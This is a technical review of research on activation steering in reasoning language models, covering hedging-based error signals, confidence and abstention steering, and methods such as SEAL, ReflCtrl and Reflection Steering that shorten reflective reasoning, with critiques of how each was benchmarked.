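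The researchers tested seven models on three benchmarks. About a quarter of the traces (25.4%) contained no hedging words, and 96.1% of those had correct answers, compared with roughly 80% of all traces. Only 4.3% of traces from Qwen3 4B had no hedges, compared with 53.3% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced just seven summaries without hedges, and three of those had wrong answers.

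Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 unhedged traces that were marked wrong and attributed all but eight to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. This raised their estimate from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they corrected only the apparent errors, and some of the 1,330 answers marked right may also have been misgraded, so the original estimate is safer.

The ratio ranked all traces about as well as stated confidence (average AUC 0.75 for each) and better than length (0.70). Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the average AUC to 0.79, so expressed doubt contains some information about errors that stated confidence does not.

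Expressed uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy when Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces on the same problem. The ratio may therefore help a user decide which answers to trust, but there is little reason to think that removing hedges would make answers more accurate.

### Pushing toward a more confident next token

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, did try to improve accuracy by raising confidence. They defined confidence at each step by how closely the activation z points toward w, the output vector of the most likely next token:

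g(z) = (wᵀz)² / ‖z‖²

The USteer method computes the gradient of this score and moves the activation a short distance in the direction that increases the score fastest. For example, if w = (0, 1) and z = (3, 4), the score g is 16/25 = 0.64, and its gradient points along (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.5 in that direction moves z to (2.6, 4.3) and raises g to 0.73. The real method also accounts for the model's normalization. USteer recalculates the direction at every token instead of using a fixed vector.

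These are the accuracies before and after steering:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9% → 54.1% | 77.7% → 79.2% |
| StrategyQA | 58.5% → 63.3% | 68.6% → 70.7% |
| GSM8K | 34.2% → 36.2% | 79.9% → 81.0% |
| AQuA | 37.8% → 39.4% | 54.7% → 55.1% |

Every score rose, but some gains were tiny. Qwen's gain on AQuA was one question out of 254. Liu and colleagues also tuned the step size separately for each benchmark.

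Both models are small and instruction-tuned and don't write long traces, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models. The score measures confidence in the next token, not in the answer. If the most likely next token is "Wait", USteer makes the model more likely to write it, which could lead to more backtracking.

### Declining to answer

A model that isn't confident can also abstain from answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on this, though it doesn't involve long reasoning. The researchers gave models factual questions with four answer choices and a fifth option to abstain. Before offering that option, they measured confidence using the calibrated probability of the chosen answer and a rating the model gave separately.

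Confidence ratings and probabilities both helped predict abstention in all four models. The ratings added information beyond the probabilities, even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's decision to answer can therefore depend on confidence that is only weakly related to whether its answer is correct.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B toward and away from confidence, which mainly changed how often the model answered. It abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Between those two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 right and 14 wrong answers at low confidence, and 50 right and 43 wrong at high confidence.

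But their vector came from comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with cases where the preference was slight. The vector may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

There is little evidence on steering abstention in text-based reasoning models. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. They built one direction from pairs of clear and ambiguous questions, and another from pairs in which one question was about something real and the other about something fictional. The questions in each pair differed only in the relevant phrase. For example, "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, because several films share that title.

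Adding either direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more on questions it should decline, while adding random vectors did not. When given a vague question about a bill, the steered model asked which bill the user meant. However, it also declined more questions it could have answered. The effects were nearly the same with thinking turned off, so they may have little to do with the reasoning. Itai and colleagues measured only whether the model abstained, not whether its remaining answers were correct.

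The method for selecting a direction can also favor particular words. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) picks the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output the first token of "unanswerable", so the chosen direction may partly reflect a preference for that word.

The remaining evidence comes from vision-language models, which may behave differently. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested these models on videos in which the outcome was hidden or impossible to predict. In 24% of the sampled cases where the thinking version of Qwen3-VL wrongly gave an answer, its reasoning had expressed doubt. They also added a direction for missing evidence to a smaller Qwen3-VL model while it answered questions about videos that did show the outcome. This raised abstention from 11% to 54% when the prompt told the model to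 say "I don't know" if evidence was lacking, but only from 0% to 1% without that instruction.

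## Benchmark trials of fixed directions that shorten reasoning

Steering toward confidence shortens traces indirectly, by making the model more likely to settle on an answer. A more direct approach computes a direction from the difference between wasteful and economical reasoning and adds it throughout the trace. This direction stays the same regardless of the question or how the reasoning is going. The best-known example, *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reported shorter traces and an accuracy gain of 11 percentage points for one small model. Most of the accuracy gain disappears when the model uses sampling instead of greedy decoding, but most of the token savings remain.

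### How SEAL builds and applies its vector

Chen and colleagues had each model solve 1,000 problems from the MATH training set and split the traces into steps at blank lines. They then sorted the steps by keyword:

| Class | Starts with | Or contains a phrase such as |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | "Alternatively" | "another way", "another approach" |
| Reflection | "Wait" | "verify", "make sure", "hold on", "seems right" |
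| Execution | Anything else | Anything else |

"Transition" here means a thought switch. The rules for classifying steps are crude. In the invented trace about multiples of 3, the step "Let me drop that and count the multiples of 6 instead" changes approach but would count as execution because it contains none of the phrases. A step that verifies the base case of an induction proof would count as reflection.

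The vector is a difference of means, taken at the blank-line token of each step:

S = (mean of h over execution steps) − (mean of h over reflection and transition steps)

During generation, SEAL adds αS to the activation at every blank line. With the default α = 1, this moves the average reflection or transition activation to the average execution activation. For example, if those averages are (1, 4) and (5, 2), then S = (4, −2), and (1, 4) + (4, −2) = (5, 2). SEAL edits only one layer, which is layer 20 in the distilled Qwen 1.5B and 7B models.

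It is unclear what the blank-line token represents. Chen and colleagues call it the first token of a step but also say it contains the information in the whole step, which is possible only if it comes at the end. S separates a model that is about to reflect from one that is about to continue if the token starts the step, but a model that has just reflected from one that hasn't if the token ends it.

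### Ablations and transfer from mathematics to code

Chen and colleagues weakened each kind of step separately in the 7B model to find out which part of the vector matters. LiveCodeBench is a set of Python programming problems.

| Kind of step weakened | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 88.0% | 44.5% |
| Reflection | 88.6% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Transition | 87.8% | 88.5% | 49.0% |
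| Reflection and transition (SEAL) | 89.4% | 88.9% | 51.7% |
| Execution | 65.0% | 79.6% | 27.5% |

Weakening execution did by far the most harm, and Chen and colleagues conclude that execution steps are essential. However, they don't report trace lengths for this test, and the model may have written so many re-checks that it ran out of tokens before answering. They also didn't test a random vector of the same size, which might have done some of the same damage.

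Reducing the keyword rules to the opening words "Wait" and "Alternatively" left the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score at 78.0% but lowered its code score from 28.5% to 25.3%. For mathematics, the vector may therefore mostly represent whether a step opens with one of those two words. Stronger steering removed more reflection and transitions but did not always raise accuracy, which suggests that some of the removed steps were useful.

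The vector built from MATH traces also worked outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 18.5% to 28.5% with 16% fewer tokens, while a vector built from coding traces raised it only to 23.8%. The mathematics vector also gave the 7B model higher accuracy than the coding vector did (51.7% versus 49.0%). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of problems in MATH. Another possible reason is that the coding vector was noisier because it came from 480 problems instead of 1,000.

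### Greedy decoding and the size of the gain

All these results used greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues also tested SEAL with sampling at temperature 0.6, averaged over three runs:

| | Greedy accuracy | Tokens saved | Sampled accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0% | 30% | 79.9% → 81.6% | 26% |
| MATH-500, 7B | 85.8% → 89.4% | 21% | 89.7% → 91.3% | 19% |
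| LiveCodeBench, 1.5B | 18.5% → 28.5% | 16% | 29.6% → 32.2% | 15% |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B | 44.5% → 51.7% | 13% | 49.7% → 56.3% | 11% |

On MATH-500, sampling alone raised the unsteered 1.5B model from 67.0% to 79.9%, more than SEAL achieved under greedy decoding. SEAL's 11-point gain therefore mostly reflects how badly greedy decoding suits this model.

Repetition loops are a likely explanation. Greedy decoding has no randomness to break a repeating pattern, so a model that starts repeating itself can continue until it hits the token cap. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if any 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, the distilled Qwen 1.5B looped in 76% of its responses to AIME problems, and the 32B version in 37%. Raising the temperature reduced looping in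 every model they tested. Most models looped more on harder problems, so the rate on MATH-500 is probably lower than on AIME.

Response lengths also point to loops and truncation. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, re-ran SEAL under greedy decoding with a cap of 10,000 tokens, as a baseline for their own nonlinear method. They give the average length of all answers and of correct answers, which is enough to calculate the average length of wrong ones. For the unsteered 1.5B model on MATH-500, the averages were 4,785 tokens for all answers and 2,390 for the 66.6% that were correct:

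(4,785 − 0.666 × 2,390) / 0.334 ≈ 9,560 tokens

| 1.5B model | Accuracy | Tokens, correct answers | Tokens, wrong answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, unsteered | 66.6% | 2,390 | 9,560 |
| MATH-500, SEAL | 78.2% | 2,003 | 7,470 |
| GSM8K, unsteered | 73.8% | 819 | 5,600 |
| GSM8K, SEAL | 81.0% | 732 | 1,970 |

The unsteered model's wrong answers on MATH-500 average so close to the token limit that most of them almost certainly reached it. The 5,600-token figure for GSM8K is also more than grade-school problems should need. SEAL shortened wrong answers far more than correct ones, and Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their results.

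If SEAL helps the model escape loops and avoid truncation, that would explain why its gain is large under greedy decoding and smaller under sampling. This is an inference, because none of these studies counted loops with and without SEAL. The best direct illustration is a single trace in which the 7B model reached the right answer, 12, several times, kept re-checking it, fell into a loop and ended with a wrong answer. To break such a loop, SEAL would have to make the next "Wait" less likely, because it adds the same vector at every blank line and so adds no randomness.

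Truncation may also explain some of the gain that remains under sampling. Chen and colleagues don't state a token cap, but their unsteered 7B model averaged 6,856 tokens on LiveCodeBench under greedy decoding, close to the 6,799 that Li and colleagues measured with a cap of 10,000. If the caps were similar, many long coding answers would still have hit the cap under sampling. That would account for the 7B model's gain on code, which was nearly as large under sampling (6.6 points) as under greedy decoding (7.2).

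Tests with sampling and a cap of 32,768 tokens found no gain in accuracy. In the CREST experiments, SEAL saved 17% of the 7B model's tokens on MATH-500 with almost no change in accuracy. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used the same cap with Qwen3-1.7B and took four samples for each of 400 MATH problems. SEAL saved 16.4% of tokens, and accuracy changed by −1.06 points (95% interval −2.38 to +0.25). On 128 competition problems, it saved only 3.7% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Qwen3-1.7B was not among the models in the original tests, but these results fit the view that SEAL saves tokens without improving the reasoning.

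### Directions from paired long and short traces

SEAL's two groups of steps come from different points in different solutions, so they also differ in content. Two other methods reduce this difference by comparing a long and a short trace for the same problem.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) introduces Activation-Steered Compression (ASC). For each of 50 questions, the model being steered wrote a verbose trace, and GPT-4o wrote a concise one with as little English as possible. The researchers fed both traces through the model being steered, took the activation at each trace's last token, and averaged the differences (concise minus verbose) to get a steering vector. ASC adds this vector, scaled by γ, at every generated token. Because GPT-4o wrote all the concise traces, the vector may also capture differences in style between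 the two models. The traces also differ in length, so the vector may encode token position.

To choose γ, Azizi and colleagues limit how far steering can move the next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. For small γ, the scores of the possible next tokens change by about aγ, where a is a measured sensitivity. A second constant, L, bounds how quickly that sensitivity changes along the direction, which adds at most ½Lγ². The divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared change in the scores, so:

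KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)²

With the limit ε set at 0.001, the approximate solution is γ = 2√ε / a when L is negligible. For example, a = 0.2 gives γ ≈ 0.32. A larger L makes the allowed γ smaller. In a sweep with the 7B model on MATH-500, accuracy began to fall at a strength close to the calculated value.

The limit is less strict than it appears. Azizi and colleagues use the median sensitivity over their calibration examples, so about half of those examples are more sensitive than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if 2,000 tokens all reached it, the divergences would add up to 2, a large change in the model's output. Some accumulation is unavoidable in a method that can halve the length of a trace.

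| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens saved | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 88.8% → 89.0% | 61% | 88.6% → 88.6% | 50% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 89.2% → 89.2% | 34% | 89.1% → 89.3% | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8% → 94.2% | 51% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 46% |

These reductions are much larger than SEAL's, with no visible loss of accuracy. The vector also transferred between the two benchmarks. The GSM8K vector shortened the 7B model's MATH-500 traces to 1,631 tokens, close to the 1,543 tokens reached with the MATH-500 vector, and accuracy was 88.8% instead of 89.0%.

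In one published example, QwQ-32B had to find the larger of two consecutive even integers whose product is 288. Without steering, it found the answer, 18, and then re-derived it several times, using 1,761 tokens. With steering, it used 788 tokens but still checked the answer once and considered a second method.

Several details make the results hard to interpret. Azizi and colleagues took their 50 examples from the benchmarks they tested on and don't mention repeated runs. They sampled with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty makes loops less likely with or without steering, so escape from loops is a weaker explanation here than for SEAL. They note that some QwQ-32B responses exceeded the token budget but don't say what the budget was. They also report a 2.73-fold speedup for the Llama model on MATH-500, although a 34% cut in tokens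 should give a speedup of only about 1.5-fold. Their accuracy and token figures for SEAL are identical to the results Chen and colleagues published for greedy decoding, so their comparison of the two methods appears to mix decoding settings.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) obtained both short and long reasoning traces from the same model. They noticed that the distilled Qwen 7B's shortest traces tended to start with "To" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the first word to be "To" usually produced a short, direct solution, which they call fast thinking.

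The researchers collected about 6,000 MATH training problems that a model solved with both a fast and a slow trace. From each pair they kept the first two steps of the fast trace and an opening of about the same length from the slow one. This removes most of the difference in length and position that affects ASC, and it avoids the ends of traces, where the activations might contain a signal to stop. The remaining difference may be partly one of tone. In one published pair, the fast trace opens with "To determine the greatest integer" and the slow one with "Okay, so I have this problem here".

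Lin and colleagues extracted the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The method first subtracts the average, which would remove what the fast-minus-slow differences have in common, so they reversed the sign of half the differences. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) share a large first coordinate, but subtracting their average leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1). Reversing the second vector gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and subtracting their average leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which preserves the shared part.

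### Accuracy at different thinking speeds

Lin and colleagues added their direction at every token in a range of later layers. A positive α makes the model think faster and a negative α makes it think more slowly. Their evaluation avoided the main problems with the SEAL tests, because they used sampling with a cap of 32,768 tokens and eight responses per question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, with the change in average token use in brackets:

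| α | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Qwen 32B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +1.7 (+21%) | +2.0 (+32%) | +1.0 (+10%) | +1.2 (+8%) |
| 4 | −1.1 (−15%) | −3.3 (−26%) | −0.2 (−11%) | −1.4 (−6%) |
| 16 | −11.2 (−60%) | −24.9 (−82%) | −3.4 (−24%) | −3.1 (−19%) |

On average, every model lost accuracy when it reasoned faster and gained a little when it reasoned more slowly. Mild steering caused only small losses, and QwQ-32B used 11% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The distilled 32B model lost more, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 69.2% to 60.8% at α = 4.

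The 7B model's results on MATH-500 can be compared with SEAL's at the same sampling temperature. At α = 4, thinking-speed control saved 18% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4%. SEAL saved 19% and raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3%. The steered scores are nearly identical, but the unsteered score was 3.2 points lower in the SEAL tests. A lower token cap in those tests would explain the gap, though the prompts or the grading may also have differed.

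A fixed strength is the same for easy and hard passages, so Lin and colleagues also tried varying α within a trace. They estimated each token's difficulty from how much the next-token predictions of the model's early layers differ from those of its last layer. When this estimate rose well above its average over the previous eight tokens, they set α to −4, then raised it by 2 per token until it reached 4. Across the four models, with AIME 2025 in place of LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points and token use fell by 8.6%.

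A control run switched α at random between −4 and 4 in the 7B model. The model then used more tokens than without steering and was less accurate than with the difficulty signal. But random switching keeps α at −4 half the time, whereas the adaptive rule returns it to 4 within a few tokens of each spike. A fairer control would trigger the same slowdowns equally often, but at random moments.

Constant steering may lower accuracy mostly on problems that need the steps it removes. Vitenko tested another fixed direction, built by editing text descriptions of Qwen3-1.7B's activations, on MATH-500. It saved 31.3% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Accuracy didn't change on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by 2.0 points on level 4 and 8.2 on level 5. Random vectors of the same length made the traces slightly longer and left accuracy about the same, so the savings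 and the losses both depend on the direction. Steering may have removed checks that the hardest problems needed, but Vitenko notes that the tests don't separate this from other effects of steering.

### Training on steered traces

Steering can also produce training data, so that the final model does not need to be steered. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, built a length direction by adding requests for long or short reasoning to the same questions. They used it to steer each model into writing GSM8K solutions of several lengths, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them, introducing shorter solutions gradually. Steering too strongly made the models repeat themselves, so the researchers first tested strengths and layers on a small sample.

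After this training, the distilled Qwen 7B used 16% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.3%. Qwen3-4B used 19% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. These figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with three responses per question and a cap of 65,536 tokens. Most of Qwen3-4B's loss came from AIME 2024, where its score dropped from 82.2% to 76.7%. Keeping only correct solutions did not prevent a loss on hard problems, perhaps because all the training examples came from grade-school mathematics. Du and colleagues also trained on only the shortest solutions, which saved more tokens but lowered accuracy substantially.

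## Trials of refined directions that target reflection more narrowly

Steering with a fixed direction saves tokens but often lowers accuracy on the hardest problems, perhaps because a raw difference of means mixes reflection with position, question content and general reasoning. Researchers have tried to isolate reflection by choosing better examples, removing unrelated components from the direction or limiting where the edit applies.

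### Keeping only reproducible examples

SEAL finds reflective steps by keyword. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, April 2026) tested how reliably the model repeats the behavior at those points. The researchers collected 541 paragraphs with reflection or transition keywords from the distilled Qwen 1.5B's traces on 100 MATH problems, then generated ten new continuations from the text before each paragraph. The behavior recurred in 16.7% of continuations on average, and at 292 of the 541 points it never recurred. It recurred in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 points, and the researchers call the other 93.3% of points unstable.

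To explain why this matters, Zhuang and colleagues model the activation at a detected point b as:

h = zδ + μ + ε

Here δ is the direction for the behavior, μ depends on the context, and ε is noise. The variable z is 1 with probability p, the rate at which the behavior comes back, and 0 otherwise. If the context terms cancel when SEAL subtracts the average execution step, the expected difference is:

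E[d] ≈ p̄δ

With a p̄ of 0.167, the vector contains about a sixth of the possible signal. Rescaling the vector restores its length but amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Keeping only the 36 stable points raises p̄ to about 0.9, which increases the signal 5.4 times. But averaging over 36 examples instead of 541 also increases the noise by a factor of √(541/36) ≈ 3.9, if the noise is independent across examples. The signal-to-noise ratio should therefore improve only about 1.4 times.

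The model also counts an unlikely reflection as a false one. If a reasoning model writes "Wait, let me verify" in one of ten attempts, it still verifies something on that attempt. The 93.3% figure therefore measures how much reflection depends on chance, not how often keywords mislabel a step.

The final vector also leaves out the four main directions along which activations for different questions vary. These are the MATH-500 scores with greedy decoding and a 4,096-token cap:

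| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

All three models used the vector from the distilled Qwen model. In a separate test with a 1,024-token cap, filtering alone scored 49.6%, compared with 42.6% for SEAL. Vectors from random sets of 36 points averaged 42.5%, so the choice of points mattered. But at half the steering strength, filtering led SEAL by only 1.6 percentage points.

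Accuracy in these tests depends heavily on whether the model finishes before the token cap. The unsteered model scored 18.2% with the 1,024-token cap, and Zhuang and colleagues chose their stability threshold under that cap, using the same 500 problems. Chen and colleagues measured 79.9% for the unsteered distilled model with sampling, slightly above the filtered vector's 78.4%. The filtered vector may simply be better than SEAL at getting the model to answer before the cap.

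### Steering only at the start of a step

*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the keyword labels but limits where the edit applies. It computes a difference of means at the first token of each step, separately for each layer's attention and MLP outputs. During generation, it adds λ times this difference only at the first token after a blank line, which may occur just 10 to 20 times in a 2,000-token trace.

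With the distilled Llama 8B on GSM8K, steering every token reduced accuracy once the steering strength λ fell below −0.2 or rose above 0.3. Steering only at the start of each step kept accuracy close to the unsteered level at much larger strengths. It was also more accurate when the two methods used the same number of tokens.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at λ = −0.96, with tokens saved in brackets. All figures are averages over ten runs. The direction came from GSM8K responses. The last column covers the high school computer science part of MMLU.

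| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | −1.8 (48.5%) | −3.8 (31.6%) | −7.7 (25.6%) |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | −0.1 (43.2%) | −2.2 (32.2%) | +0.2 (23.7%) |
| QwQ-32B | −0.1 (32.4%) | −0.3 (20.9%) | −0.1 (11.4%) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that much reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models. Increasing reflection also brought little benefit. With λ = 0.48, the Llama model used 50% more tokens on MATH-500 but gained only 0.9 points.

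On MATH-500, the Llama model lost accuracy mostly on questions it could often solve. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8% on the easiest group and from 60.0% to 53.2% on the middle group, but only from 12.5% to 12.3% on the hardest. This looks different from Vitenko's result, where the hardest MATH level lost the most. One reason is that Yan and colleagues grouped questions by the model's own accuracy, so the hardest group had little accuracy left to lose. Questions that scored badly by chance would also tend to score better on a second run, which could hide a small loss.

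They also argue that uncertainty triggers reflection. Next-token entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflective step and 0.60 in other steps. This comparison pools 1,319 questions, so differences in difficulty between questions could explain the gap.

### Projecting the direction onto a subspace

A difference of means also contains sampling noise, spread over thousands of dimensions. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to remove this noise with a method called Manifold Steering. They first found that a single direction captures the tendency to overthink and that steering along it helps. According to Yue and colleagues, Huang's group then found that overthinking occupies a low-dimensional part of activation space, and projected the intervention onto that part.

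If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, projecting a direction d gives:

d′ = QQᵀd

Suppose the true direction has length 1 and lies in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 2,000-dimensional space, and sampling adds noise of about 0.05 in every dimension. The total noise has length 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 2.2, so the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with the true one. Projecting the estimate onto the subspace reduces the noise to length 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16 and raises the similarity to about 0.99.

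The projection works only if the subspace contains the true direction, and it removes only what lies outside the subspace. Question content and position also vary a lot between activations, so the projection may well keep them.

### Reflection Steering

Hu and colleagues addressed this remaining overlap in Reflection Steering, published in August 2026. They compute a raw difference of means over all tokens in the labeled passages and project it onto the main directions of variation, much as Manifold Steering does. They then remove the part that points along the average activation of reflective and non-reflective tokens together. If μ is that average scaled to unit length, the result before rescaling is:

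d = (I − μμᵀ)QQᵀd_raw

Hu and colleagues use μ as a rough stand-in for general reasoning, although it includes anything the tokens have in common. For example, if there are equal numbers of reflective and non-reflective tokens, with average activations of (4, 4.5) and (2, 3.5), the raw difference is (2, 1) and the overall average is (3, 4). Scaling that average to unit length gives μ = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of (2, 1) along μ leaves (0.8, −0.6).

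| Average projection on | Reflective | Non-reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Raw direction (unit length) | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Purified direction | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Removing 30% of the projection on the raw direction would substantially change both reflective and non-reflective activations. With the purified direction, it changes each by only 0.15, but in opposite directions. Non-reflective activations move slightly toward the reflective ones, so the edit reduces the contrast between the two groups as well as suppressing reflection.

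In held-out traces from Qwen3-30B, the raw direction's overlap with μ was 0.033. Projecting the direction onto the main directions of variation changed the overlap to 0.039, and removing the component along μ then reduced it to 0.0004, about the same as for random vectors. If these figures are squared cosines, the last step rotates the direction by only about 11 degrees. That rotation can still have a large effect, because activations may be very large along μ.

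Hu and colleagues also use 20 calibration problems to choose which layers to edit. They keep a layer if editing it alone reduces reflection markers at every tested strength, reduces them more as the edit gets stronger, and doesn't cause repetition loops. This leaves 14 of 44 candidate layers in Qwen3-30B, 2 of 34 in Qwen3-8B and 6 in QwQ-32B. At those layers they apply projection removal with α = 0.7, which keeps 70% of the component.

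### Token savings and the equivalence test

The tests used temperature 0.6 and a cap of 32,768 tokens. Across three models and two benchmarks, Reflection Steering saved an average of 16.9% of tokens, ranging from 6.6% to 26.4%. For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran CREST, which edits attention heads, and ReflCtrl at their default settings. These are averages over three seeds for Qwen3-30B:

| Method | MATH accuracy | Tokens saved | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens saved |
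|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | | 71.9% | |
| CREST | 95.3% | −8.3% | 68.5% | 3.4% |
| ReflCtrl | 94.5% | 14.3% | 70.4% | 17.7% |
| Reflection Steering | 95.4% | 23.4% | 70.4% | 21.0% |

The MATH columns cover the 350 MATH-500 problems not used to build the direction. On all 500 problems, Reflection Steering saved 21.8%, so including the 150 used to build the direction did not inflate the savings.

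The comparison still gives Reflection Steering an advantage, because Hu and colleagues chose α = 0.7 after seeing summaries of the results and did not tune CREST or ReflCtrl this way. CREST shortened traces in its original tests, so its longer traces here may come from a default setting that doesn't suit Qwen3-30B.

The accuracy figures for QwQ-32B look unreliable. Without steering, the model scored 75.6% on MATH-500 in these tests but 93.1% in tests by Yan and colleagues, though its traces were of similar length in both. The grader may have rejected many correct answers.

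Hu and colleagues used an equivalence test to check that steering preserves accuracy. The test requires the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy to fall within a chosen margin, here one percentage point either way. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough, because it may only mean that the sample was too small.

| Problems | Accuracy change | Interval | Within one point? |
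|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −0.13 | −0.60 to +0.33 | Yes |
| MATH-500, 350 unused problems | +0.10 | −0.51 to +0.70 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | −1.52 | −4.38 to +1.18 | No |

They also fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it on 500 new MATH problems. It saved 21.0% of tokens, compared with their target of 10%. Accuracy fell by 0.60 points, with a lower bound of −1.69, so this test did not establish equivalence within one point. The token savings are well supported, but the evidence for equivalence comes from results that had already influenced the choice of α.

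### Which parts of Reflection Steering matter

Hu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time on GPQA-Diamond:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.7% | |
| Full method | 70.7% | 20.9% |
| Without removing the part along μ | 67.2% | 43.4% |
| Without projection onto the main directions of variation | 71.2% | 15.8% |
| All candidate layers | 66.7% | 22.1% |
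| Adding a vector instead of removing a projection | 69.2% | −27.8% |

The drop in accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2% is only seven of 198 questions, but the token differences are large. Removing the part along μ halved the token savings, which fits the idea that the raw direction affects far more than reflection. Editing all candidate layers saved almost no extra tokens and may have reduced accuracy.

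The additive version made traces longer, but ReflCtrl also adds a vector and saved 17.7% on the same benchmark. The longer traces may therefore come from the additive version's strength or the layers it edits.

### Steering toward a region of efficient reasoning

The methods so far push activations away from reflection without specifying where they should end up. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, September 2026) instead defines a target region and moves an activation only when it falls outside that region.

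Ideally, the region would contain steps that make progress, meaning they shorten the remaining work by at least their own length without lowering the chance of a correct answer. For example, a 100-token step that cuts the expected remaining length from 3,000 tokens to 2,500 makes 400 tokens of progress. Hou and colleagues estimated this in a few traces by sampling ten continuations before and after each step, which takes far too much compute to do during generation.

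As a substitute, they gave the model each question with its correct answer, asked for a compact derivation, and kept only the text written after the reasoning. They compared the activations at the blank lines in these derivations with those in ordinary traces. When they reduced the activations to 10 to 16 dimensions, those from the compact derivations clustered together, and those from the ordinary traces were spread around them.

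To draw the region's boundary, they divided the ordinary activations into eight clusters and fitted a flat boundary between each cluster and the compact derivations. They then shifted each boundary outward to keep at least 90% of the compact steps inside. During generation, the method moves any blank-line activation outside the region to the nearest point inside:

x′ = x + Uᵀ(z* − Ux)

U maps the activation to the smaller space, and z* is the nearest allowed point in that space. If the allowed region required both coordinates to be at most 3, (5, 1) would move to (3, 1) and (2, 1) would stay put. The part of the activation outside this space doesn't change.

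Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of four models and six benchmarks, with 12% to 53% fewer tokens. The table shows two of the models, with the change in tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.6% → 92.2% (−29%) | 95.2% → 95.8% (−23%) |
| AIME 2025 | 26.9% → 39.0% (−19%) | 60.2% → 67.1% (−12%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.9% → 51.0% (−36%) | 53.2% → 57.5% (−17%) |
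| LiveCodeBench | 58.9% → 61.2% (−18%) | 87.7% → 88.5% (−12%) |

Hou and colleagues used temperature 0.6, with 16 samples per question on AIME. They capped the distilled models' outputs at 16,384 tokens, which probably explains much of the 12-point AIME gain. In the CREST experiments, with a 32,768-token cap, the same model scored 43.3% on AIME 2025 without steering, more than it scored with steering in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

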